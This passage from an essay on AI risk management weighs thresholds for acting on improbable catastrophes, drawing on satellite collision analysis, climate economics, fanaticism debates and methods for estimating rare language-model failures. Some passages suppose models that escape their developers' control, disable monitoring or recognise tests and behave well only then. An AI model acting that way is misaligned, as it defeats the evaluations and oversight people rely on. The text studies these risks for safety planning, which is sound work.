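The formula from the first view, p* = λc/(rL), supports this because the threshold p* is inversely proportional to the loss L. If one loss gives a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a loss a million times larger gives 1 in 10 billion, with all else equal. If L has no upper limit, then for any positive probability, some loss is large enough to put the threshold below it, so no positive probability is always safe to ignore.

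Satellite operators never get near that point. A collision destroys a satellite and endangers others nearby, but the loss can't exceed the value of everything in orbit. AI failures may have no comparable limit. In the invented figures for the first view, copies of a model that spread beyond the company's control would kill a million people. Work on that danger averted only 0.01 expected deaths per staff-month, the lowest return on the list. If the copies would kill all 8 billion people alive, the return rises to 80 and the danger moves to the top of the list. Its threshold falls from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 200 million, although its probability is still 1 in a million.

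### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) considers a future with 10 billion lives per century for a billion years, or 10¹⁷ lives. With a loss of that size, the threshold for the stray copies would be about 1 in 2.5 quadrillion. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conclusion that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Tarsney lists AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as possible causes of such a catastrophe.

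On these numbers, reducing an improbable risk of catastrophe can do more expected good than more certain ways of helping people. Tarsney starts from a forecast of a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and assumes that a tenth of that risk comes from biotechnology. By one published estimate, spending 250 billion dollars would cut the biotechnology risk by a hundredth. Each dollar would then lower the chance of extinction by 4 in 10¹⁷, which saves four lives on average if 10¹⁷ are at stake. The best public health programmes spend about 3,500 dollars for each life they save.

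Critics doubt that the future is worth so much, because humanity could survive this century and die out in the next. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 per cent per century, the expected future would last about 100 centuries and contain about 10¹² lives, a hundred-thousandth of the earlier figure. Tarsney replies that the risk might fall sharply once humanity is wiser or has settled other planets, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 0.1 per cent. A 0.1 per cent chance of 10¹⁷ lives is still an expected 10¹⁴ lives. But this reply relies on a small probability of a vast future, so it won't persuade anyone who already distrusts such reasoning. Someone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing can also limit L to the people alive at the time.

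### When nobody knows how bad the worst case is

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about the worst outcomes can outweigh every other consideration. He arrived at an unlimited loss without counting the future lives that extinction would prevent.

The model compares the present with a time about two centuries away. Future consumption, after climate damage, is uncertain. Weitzman measures it on a logarithmic scale, so each step down divides consumption by the same factor. A given loss hurts people more when they are poorer. In the numerical version, the harm grows as 1/C, where C is consumption, so it doubles each time consumption halves.

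Society has to use a finite number of observations to estimate how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If it knew the spread exactly, it could use a bell curve, on which the probability of extreme outcomes quickly becomes negligible. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data instead gives the Student-t distribution, which has "fat" tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly. With about ten observations, the chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under the bell curve.

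On the logarithmic scale, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, while the harm grows exponentially. The harm eventually grows faster than the probability falls, so there is no limit to how much present consumption society should give up for one more guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. More data make the tail thinner, but the result holds for any finite amount of data. The theorem also requires that prior beliefs leave enough probability on very large spreads, and that people stay averse to risk as consumption approaches zero.

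Weitzman argued that the less we know about the tail, the more it should count, which is the opposite of the argument that coarse evidence justifies rounding a tiny probability down to zero. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen disasters whose worst cases might be comparable to those of climate change, though he thought climate change more serious. Unlike advanced AI, asteroids have a record of past impacts that narrows down their probability, which is partly why he worried less about them.

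William Nordhaus, also a climate economist, disputed how widely the theorem applies. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows that even with a fat tail, the expected loss in a simplified version of the model is finite unless the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. He also objects to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, a society would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10 to the power of a million.

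Nordhaus adds that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they would not affect what we should do, however terrible they were. In the threshold formula, r would be zero for those impacts. An AI developer should likewise ask how much of the worst case its safety work would prevent.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups. Some critics doubt that the theorem matters for choosing policies, and others doubt that the tails are fat. Millner finds that modest changes to the model can answer both objections. For example, cutting emissions may leave a fat tail in place, so the loss can stay infinite under every available policy. He accepts the third criticism, that the theorem depends on how near-total ruin is valued. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change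 Policy*, makes the same criticism. If the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail.

A rough calculation supports these critics. With ten observations, a small spread and harm inversely proportional to consumption, probability times harm shrinks as consumption falls to about 1/60,000 of today's level, then grows without limit. Nobody could survive on so little, so the infinite expected harm comes from differences between worlds in which everyone is already dead.

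Weitzman himself limits the loss by setting a level of consumption below which civilisation dies. Let V be the value of survival as a multiple of current consumption, and q the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. With harm that grows as 1/C, the share of consumption that society should pay to remove the risk is

share = qV/(1 + qV)

Estimates of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a V of about 100 for an individual. Weitzman thinks the figure for civilisation is probably much higher.

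| Chance of catastrophe, q | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

All these answers are finite, but they depend heavily on V, which nobody knows how to measure. The theorem's practical lesson still holds without the infinite result. An analyst who caps the loss has to defend the cap, because it may determine the answer. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

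### The case for accepting tiny probabilities

Fanaticism, in philosophy, is the view that a tiny probability can outweigh anything if the stakes are high enough. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines a version about disasters, which holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. Most people find this hard to believe, but the alternatives have strange results too.

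Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of three unattractive features. Suppose a developer can fund a project that is certain to save 1,000 lives. Someone offers to swap it for one with a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000, then for one with a 98 per cent chance of saving 4,000, and so on. Each swap doubles the number of lives and multiplies the chance of success by 0.99. After 1,375 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a million, and the number of lives has more than 400 digits.

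A developer that prefers the last project to the first is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because it gives up a certain gain for a tiny chance of an enormous one. A developer that refuses a swap partway through, and would refuse it however large the gain, is timid. The only other possibility is to prefer each project to the one before but still prefer the first to the last. These preferences are non-transitive, so the developer could keep cycling through the projects.

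No real developer could make all these swaps, because it would run out of lives to save. Doubling 1,000 lives 47 times takes the total past 10¹⁷ and still leaves a 62 per cent chance of success. If each swap added only 2 per cent more lives, reaching 10¹⁷ would take about 1,630 swaps and leave a 1 in 13 million chance of success, but a developer could reasonably refuse a swap that offered so little. The paradox is a serious problem for a general theory of value, but it does not show that a developer with a finite number of lives at stake must be reckless or timid.

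Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts the fanatical conclusion because rejecting it has four consequences that he considers worse. Two of them are timidity, which means turning down attractive trade-offs, and having to either rank some pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability.

The third is that the right choice can depend on remote events that the choice does not affect. A developer deciding between two safety projects might first have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The fourth is that the developer may not rank two projects the way it already knows it would after learning more.

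Tarsney says that Russell and others have shown that the principles behind arguments of this kind contradict each other once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. The contradiction does not arise in a finite list of failure modes, so it is a reason to doubt the principles rather than a direct refutation. Barrett, who defends moderation, replies that fanatics face some of the same difficulties. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against Russell's objections.

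### Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism also makes a decision-maker easy to exploit. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* cites this argument, from Bostrom (2009), as a compelling objection to fanaticism about one's own interests.

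The letter-writer who warns that a model's spelling corrections will end humanity could use the same trick. Suppose the safety team gives the story a 1-in-a-trillion chance of being true, and preventing the disaster would take one staff-month. At the earlier shadow price of 0.4 deaths per staff-month, the writer only has to claim more than 400 billion deaths to justify the work under this view.

The team could answer that larger claims are less believable. This works if multiplying the claimed deaths by ten always cuts the claim's probability by more than a factor of ten, so that the expected loss falls as the claim grows. That is plausible for a letter from a stranger, who can write a larger number with no more effort. It is less plausible for a failure mode that researchers have studied, because the mechanism that would let a model kill a billion people might also let it kill everyone.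 The team can therefore dismiss the letter for its lack of evidence without dismissing every improbable catastrophe.

### Putting a limit on how much a loss can count

Another way to stop the mugger is to use a bounded utility function, which limits how much any outcome can count. Suppose a developer counts a loss of L deaths as

BL/(B + L)

with B set at 10 billion. A million deaths then count as almost exactly a million, 8 billion as 4.4 billion, and 10¹⁷ as just under 10 billion. For the stray copies, the threshold can't fall below 1 in 250 million at the same shadow price, however many deaths a letter-writer claims.

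This limit distorts choices between very large losses. The developer would rather accept a 50 per cent chance of 10¹⁷ deaths than a certainty of 100 billion, because it counts the first as 5 billion and the second as 9.1 billion. If the formula applies to all deaths in history, it also runs into Wilkinson's Egyptian problem. Learning that 10 billion more people had died in ancient disasters would cut the weight of each additional death to a quarter of its previous value, but the weight of killing 8 billion people only to about a third. Because the two weights fall by different proportions, the discovery might change a developer's choice between a small disaster and extinction.

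Bounded utility does not always prevent small changes in probability from dominating, either. Tarsney points out that real decisions are rarely choices between a sure benefit and a long shot. Humanity may already have a substantial chance of going extinct, and a safety project changes that chance slightly. If someone thinks that humanity will probably survive and that the future will then be close to the best possible, saving one more life in that future adds almost nothing to bounded utility. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can therefore still count for more than saving that life.

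A stricter rule would always prefer a large enough sure benefit to a small enough change in the probability of catastrophe. Tarsney shows that someone following such a rule can make a series of choices that returns them to where they began. Imagine a million equally likely futures. A developer following the rule accepts a deal that saves ten lives in every future but loses 10 million lives in one of them. It then accepts the same deal again and again, with the large loss in a different future each time, until every future has had one. Every future has now gained 10 million lives and lost 10 million, so the million deals have changed nothing, even though the developer considered each one an improvement.

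Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but also derives a threshold that does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. It uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. We are very uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from our choices, including how well past people and animals lived. Under some technical assumptions, including that the value of separate lives adds up, this uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure benefit. It does so roughly when

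probability gained > sure benefit / spread of background uncertainty

provided the catastrophe is much larger than that spread. If the spread is a billion lives, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in a billion beats saving one life for certain. Below that level, stochastic dominance doesn't settle the matter, however large the catastrophe, and someone who rejects fanaticism may decline.

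### Dividing a finite budget among extreme risks

Even if every catastrophe were infinitely bad, the developer would still have a limited number of staff-months. If several dangers have an infinite expected loss, the developer needs some other way to choose among them, because expected loss can't rank them. Halving the probability of one averts an infinite expected loss, and so does lowering the probability of another by a billionth.

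One solution is to rank projects by how much they lower the probability of catastrophe per unit of effort. Consider a hypothetical developer that has 40 staff-months and faces two dangers, either of which would cause extinction.

| Failure mode | p | r | Staff-months | Fall in probability | Deaths averted if L is 8 billion | Deaths averted if L is 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model takes control from its developers | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 40 | 5 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 5 × 10¹² |
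| Model designs a pathogen that kills everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 8 in 100,000 | 640,000 | 8 × 10¹² |

The ratio between the returns on the two projects is

(p₁r₁L/c₁) / (p₂r₂L/c₂) = p₁r₁c₂ / (p₂r₂c₁)

L cancels, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much extinction matters. Work on the pathogen lowers the chance of extinction by 2 in a million per staff-month, compared with 1.25 in a million for work on loss of control. The developer should therefore work on the pathogen, although it is only a tenth as likely as loss of control.

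The threshold doesn't fall to zero here either. When the best alternative use of the staff also prevents extinction, the shadow price λ rises in proportion to L, and L cancels out of p* = λc/(rL). With the pathogen as the alternative, the threshold for work on loss of control is 1 in 625 whatever the value of L. The developer therefore doesn't work on a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction from loss of control, because its budget is finite and the same effort reduces the total risk more when spent on the pathogen.

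The comparison also makes the letter-writer's task harder. If extinction would kill 10¹⁷ people, each staff-month on the pathogen saves 2 × 10¹¹ lives on average. A letter with a 1-in-a-trillion chance of being true would have to claim more than 2 × 10²³ deaths to take priority over that work. The writer can still claim that many, unless the developer also caps the loss it will count.

Ranking catastrophes by probability, like limiting their total probability, works only when they are about equally bad. It would treat a disaster that killed half of humanity, after which civilisation might recover, as no better than extinction. But a developer that always put extinction first would spend its whole budget on ever smaller reductions in that risk and have nothing left for preventing an attack on a power grid.

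Capping the loss lets the developer rank all the dangers on one list. The developer could set the cap at 8 billion deaths and check whether the ranking changes with a cap of 10¹². The dispute about future generations affects the decision only if the ranking changes, and in that case the developer at least knows which assumption the decision depends on.

It could also adopt a separate rule for catastrophes, such as reserving part of the budget for extinction risks and ranking the projects within that part by probability. A limit on the total probability of extinction, as in the second view, would have a similar effect. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) explains that society has to consider such dangers together, because it should not necessarily avert them all even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. In Weitzman's example, a society might be willing to give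 up 83 per cent of its consumption to remove one threat, but it couldn't give up that much again to remove a second.

The developer can calculate what it gives up by keeping a reserve. In the first view's example, it spent 100 staff-months on biological weapons and loss of monitoring and averted 80 expected deaths. Suppose it now reserves 40 of those staff-months for the pathogen that would kill everyone. The other 60 cover the smaller biological weapon and the power grid, and avert 56 expected deaths. The developer therefore averts 24 fewer expected deaths from smaller catastrophes in return for an 8-in-100,000 reduction in the chance of extinction. That is worthwhile if extinction counts for more than 300,000 deaths, so on these figures the developer can justify the reserve without counting future generations or accepting fanaticism.

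## Can the probability of a rare AI failure be estimated well enough?

All four views require a developer to know roughly how likely a failure mode is, whether to rank it, add it to a total, compare it with a cut-off or multiply it by the size of the loss. Satellite operators calculate collision probabilities from tracking data, and even they can get a reassuringly low probability when the data are bad.

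### How poor tracking makes a collision look unlikely

Suppose a satellite and a piece of debris have a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 500 metres. The table uses the usual approximation for Pc and varies only σ, the uncertainty in their relative position.

| Uncertainty, σ | Pc | Decision at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 2 in 100 million | Stay |
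| 354 metres | 1.5 in 10,000 | Move |
| 5 kilometres | 2 in a million | Stay |

The operator leaves the satellite where it is in both the first and last rows, in the first because the data place the debris well clear of it and in the last because they barely locate the debris. Pc peaks when σ equals the miss distance divided by √2, which here is 354 metres. Beyond that peak, worse tracking lowers Pc, an effect called probability dilution. With σ at 5 kilometres, even a predicted direct hit would have a Pc of only 2 in a million, so this operator would not move the satellite whatever the predicted miss distance.

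Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare assessing the risk of a satellite collision to locating two cars in a large car park. If we know that the cars are on opposite sides, we can be confident that they are not next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be next to each other, but only because few pairs of cars are. Better information could easily show that they are.

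*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) argues that dilution reveals a basic fault in using Pc to measure risk. It distinguishes randomness in a satellite's path from ignorance of that path. If a satellite on a collision course fired a faulty thruster in a random direction, the added randomness would make a collision less likely. Recalculating Pc from worse data lowers it in the same way, even though the satellite's path hasn't changed.

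They calculated how often an operator would detect a head-on collision using a probability threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA's analysts had used to identify high-risk events. The operator detects 91 per cent of such collisions when the uncertainty σ is ten times the objects' combined radius, 65 per cent when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, that limit is about 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are common.

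Their false confidence theorem generalises the point. Whatever the true position is, some false statement about it will almost always receive a high probability. The proof uses a tiny region around the true position. The statement "the object is outside this region" is false, but the region is so small that the calculation gives the statement a probability close to 1. The theorem doesn't show that such statements always matter in practice, and Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check this case by case. They do matter in orbit, because "these objects will not collide" is a statement of this kind.

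An accurate Pc can still leave an operator unprotected. Suppose a million encounters produce the data in the last row of the table. If Pc is right, about two of them end in a collision. An operator who never moves accepts a very small risk each time, but fails to prevent any of the collisions. The operator can use Pc to estimate how many satellites will be lost, but needs the detection rate to judge whether the warning system works.

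### Does someone have to show danger, or safety?

Balch and colleagues propose a rule that, like the test that assumes a collision is coming, has operators move a satellite unless the data show that the objects are apart. The operator draws a region around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, and moves the satellite if the regions overlap. With σ at 5 kilometres and a 95 per cent region, an operator would have to move the satellite for any predicted miss under about 12 kilometres.

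Hejduk and colleagues defend the opposite default for NASA. They treat the decision as a hypothesis test that starts from the assumption that the objects will miss, so the operator needs good data showing a danger before moving the spacecraft. One reason is that manoeuvres carry risks of their own, such as a stuck thruster. Another is workload, which they measured on about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018 involving twelve NASA spacecraft. The table counts the conjunctions with diluted probabilities that would have called for action two days before the closest approach.

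| Rule | Conjunctions calling for action |
|---|---|
| Pc above 1 in 10,000 | 48 |
| Highest Pc that better tracking might reveal, above 1 in 10,000 | 95 |
| 95 per cent uncertainty region touches the satellite | 364 |

The middle rule shrinks σ until Pc peaks, and the operator decides based on that peak value. In the earlier example, this would raise Pc from 2 in a million to 1.5 in 10,000, and the operator would move the satellite.

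Hejduk and colleagues add that everyone who launches a satellite already accepts the much larger risk from debris too small to track, and that an ambiguous conjunction adds little to that risk. This argument is weaker than the one about workload, because a large unavoidable risk doesn't make a smaller avoidable one acceptable unless the burden of avoiding it outweighs the benefit.

An AI developer can arrive at a diluted probability without using a formula. A developer who knows little about a model may judge it unlikely to disable its operators' monitoring because that is only one of the countless ways it could behave. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the two cars in the car park. The treatment of failure modes that nobody has studied then depends on the choice of default.

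### What a run of clean tests shows

The simplest evidence about an AI failure comes from running the model many times and counting failures. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If an AI system fails with a small probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is about e^(-np), which falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A developer that sees no failures in n runs can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1 in a million takes about three million.

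Published evaluations are often much smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite one that found no instances of the misconduct it tested for in 2,800 runs, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 930. At a billion runs a day, that result would be compatible with a million failures a day. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the volume of use, and it also depends on what the tester counts as a failure (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent once the public uses a model.

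The thresholds in the earlier tables are stricter than they look, because they apply to the total chance of a catastrophe rather than the chance per run. Suppose a model does a million tasks a year in which it could disable its monitoring, and that doing so even once would lead to disaster. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, its failure rate per task has to be below 1 in 10 billion, and showing that takes 30 billion runs without a failure. A satellite operator doesn't have this problem because Pc and the threshold both apply to a single conjunction.

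Testing each request only once can also miss harmful behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

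### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have tried to get more out of each test than a count of failures. One technique, importance sampling, makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. Each failure counts in proportion to how much less likely it was under the original conditions:

weight = probability under original conditions / probability under altered conditions

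Suppose 1,000 altered runs produce 100 failures, each of which would be 10,000 times less likely without the alterations. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Direct testing would need several hundred thousand runs to measure that rate with any precision.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare output in very small models with one, two or four layers. The stand-in for a failure was a particular word fragment appearing as the model's next output, with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs on each kind of input, then gave each method computation equivalent to about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

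A second approach fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to rarer outputs. It was less accurate but doesn't require finding an input that triggers the failure, which could matter for a model whose outputs are so scrambled that no search would find one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that methods based on searching for inputs often estimate the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero. A developer who used that zero to calculate expected loss would ignore the failure, however many people it could kill.

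More recent work has studied larger models and more realistic failures. Angell and colleagues altered the internal activity of models with up to 14 billion parameters to make harmful answers more common. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas direct sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many.

Reichherzer and colleagues used the effect of safety training to estimate rare failure rates. One of their models had learned to compare secret codes securely but occasionally wrote insecure code. Two thousand runs before training and two thousand after typically produced no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell from them whether the training had helped. They reversed the change that training had made and exaggerated the reversal until 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They then measured how quickly the failure rate was changing at that point and extrapolated back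 to the trained model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, including for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. The method requires the models from before and after training, which a developer has but an outside tester may not.

Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a tester might keep the worst tenth of the responses, generate prompts similar to those that caused them, and repeat. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the responses, and a fifth of the final responses are failures,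 the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

Eshra and colleagues needed only the models' answers, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In these two models they measured excessively long output, a failure that wastes computing power but is not catastrophic. They warn that their probabilities apply to artificial prompts and are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

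### Forecasting from near misses

A developer can also learn from prompts that almost cause a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the chance that each prompt would produce a specified harmful behaviour. They converted this chance, p, into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

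Suppose the worst of 100 prompts causes a failure 1 time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000. The line predicts that the worst of 10,000 will cause one about 1 time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 60. The developer can therefore forecast failures even though it has seen none in ordinary testing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, mainly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third were too low.

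A tenfold error is small for an event nobody has observed, but it can change how a developer divides its budget. In the earlier staff-month example, lowering the probability of lost monitoring by a factor of ten moved that work from second place to below work on the power grid. The forecasts also extended at most about a thousand times beyond the test data. A developer that tested a million prompts and expected ten billion would need a forecast that extended ten thousand times beyond its test data.

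### Where the extrapolation breaks

The forecast assumes that real use resembles the test. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not their kind, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may start using a model in new ways. Even small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion. For the most dangerous rewording, it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times as high.

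Rare kinds of prompt can make a forecast inaccurate even when testers draw their prompts from the same source as real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which 0.32 per cent of prompts are optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts will probably include none of them, while a deployment of 891 will almost certainly include at least one. A line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

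A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility of a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training and behaves well only when it is. If such a model recognised every test, it would be as likely as a safe model to pass 30,000 of them, so a clean record wouldn't help the developer tell the two apart. Satellite tracking has errors, but it doesn't have this problem, because debris doesn't respond to being tracked.

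Wu and Hilton suggest that developers estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour across a range of inputs broad enough to include, with at least a small probability, anything the model might encounter in use. Some of these inputs would be ones the model couldn't distinguish from real use, but they would be a tiny fraction of the total, so the method would have to be accurate for extremely small probabilities. Researchers have shown such accuracy only on very small models and simple outputs.

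All these methods also need a judge that can recognise the failure. Angell and colleagues point out that AI judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that its judge didn't detect. Someone must also specify the failure in advance, so the methods can't score a failure nobody has imagined. Satellite operators have a similar problem with debris too small to track, but they can estimate how much of it there is. AI developers have no comparable estimate of the failure modes they have missed.

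### What experts forecast

A developer has to rely on judgement for a catastrophe that nobody can test for. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the warnings engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

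Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely, though few are tiny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median estimate of its probability was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Both exercises took place well before the AI systems of 2026.

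The tournament's two medians come to yearly risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 when spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. A developer with a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would act on one group's forecast and not on the other's. The forecasts also cover every company, every model and every way that AI might cause extinction. To get a probability for one failure mode in one model, the developer would have to divide up the forecasts, and the experts' figures provide no basis for doing so.

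They are more useful as a check on the developer's own estimates. If a company's figures for all its failure modes added up to a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a billion, it would need to explain why it was so much safer than either group thought AI as a whole would be. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes the related point that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are not tiny, unlike those in Pascal's mugging. A developer therefore can't dismiss them as it would the mugger's promise.

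### The chance that the estimate is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

where X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed. Suppose a model of some risk gives a probability of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the probability is 1 in 1,000. The total is then

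0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A 1 per cent chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves something out. If the theory, model and calculation each had a 99 per cent chance of being adequate, the argument would have about a 3 per cent chance of being flawed.

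*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. One physicist spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the figure is mostly an estimate of the risk if the physics is right.

For the same reason, an AI developer can learn only a limited amount from more tests. Suppose again that there is a 1 per cent chance the tests are misleading, perhaps because the model recognises them, and that the failure rate in that case is 1 in 1,000. The last column assumes that if the tests are not misleading, the failure rate is at its upper bound.

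| Clean runs | Upper bound from the tests | Failure rate allowing for misleading tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Increasing the number of test runs from three million to three billion hardly changes the answer, so the developer would do better to investigate whether the tests resemble real use.

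One objection is that uncertainty could equally mean that the risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion but can rise by much more. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. They answer that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in 10,000, and the total in the first example drops to about 1 in 10 million. The arguments do have to be independent, though. Two sets of tests that the model can recognise as tests would fail together, while a test and a study of the model's internal workings might not.

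The result still depends on a guess about how likely the disaster is if the argument fails. If that guess is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the first total falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. The formula therefore doesn't oblige a safety team to take every strange letter seriously. A story about spelling corrections ending humanity is very unlikely to be true even if the team's argument against it is flawed. The formula matters most where there is independent reason to expect danger, such as a record of models exceeding their instructions.

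### Acting on an upper bound

A cautious developer could assume each failure mode is as probable as the evidence allows. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits of catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer methods that overestimate, since an underestimate can miss a real failure. They add that overestimates can cause false alarms and lead auditors to look in the wrong places.

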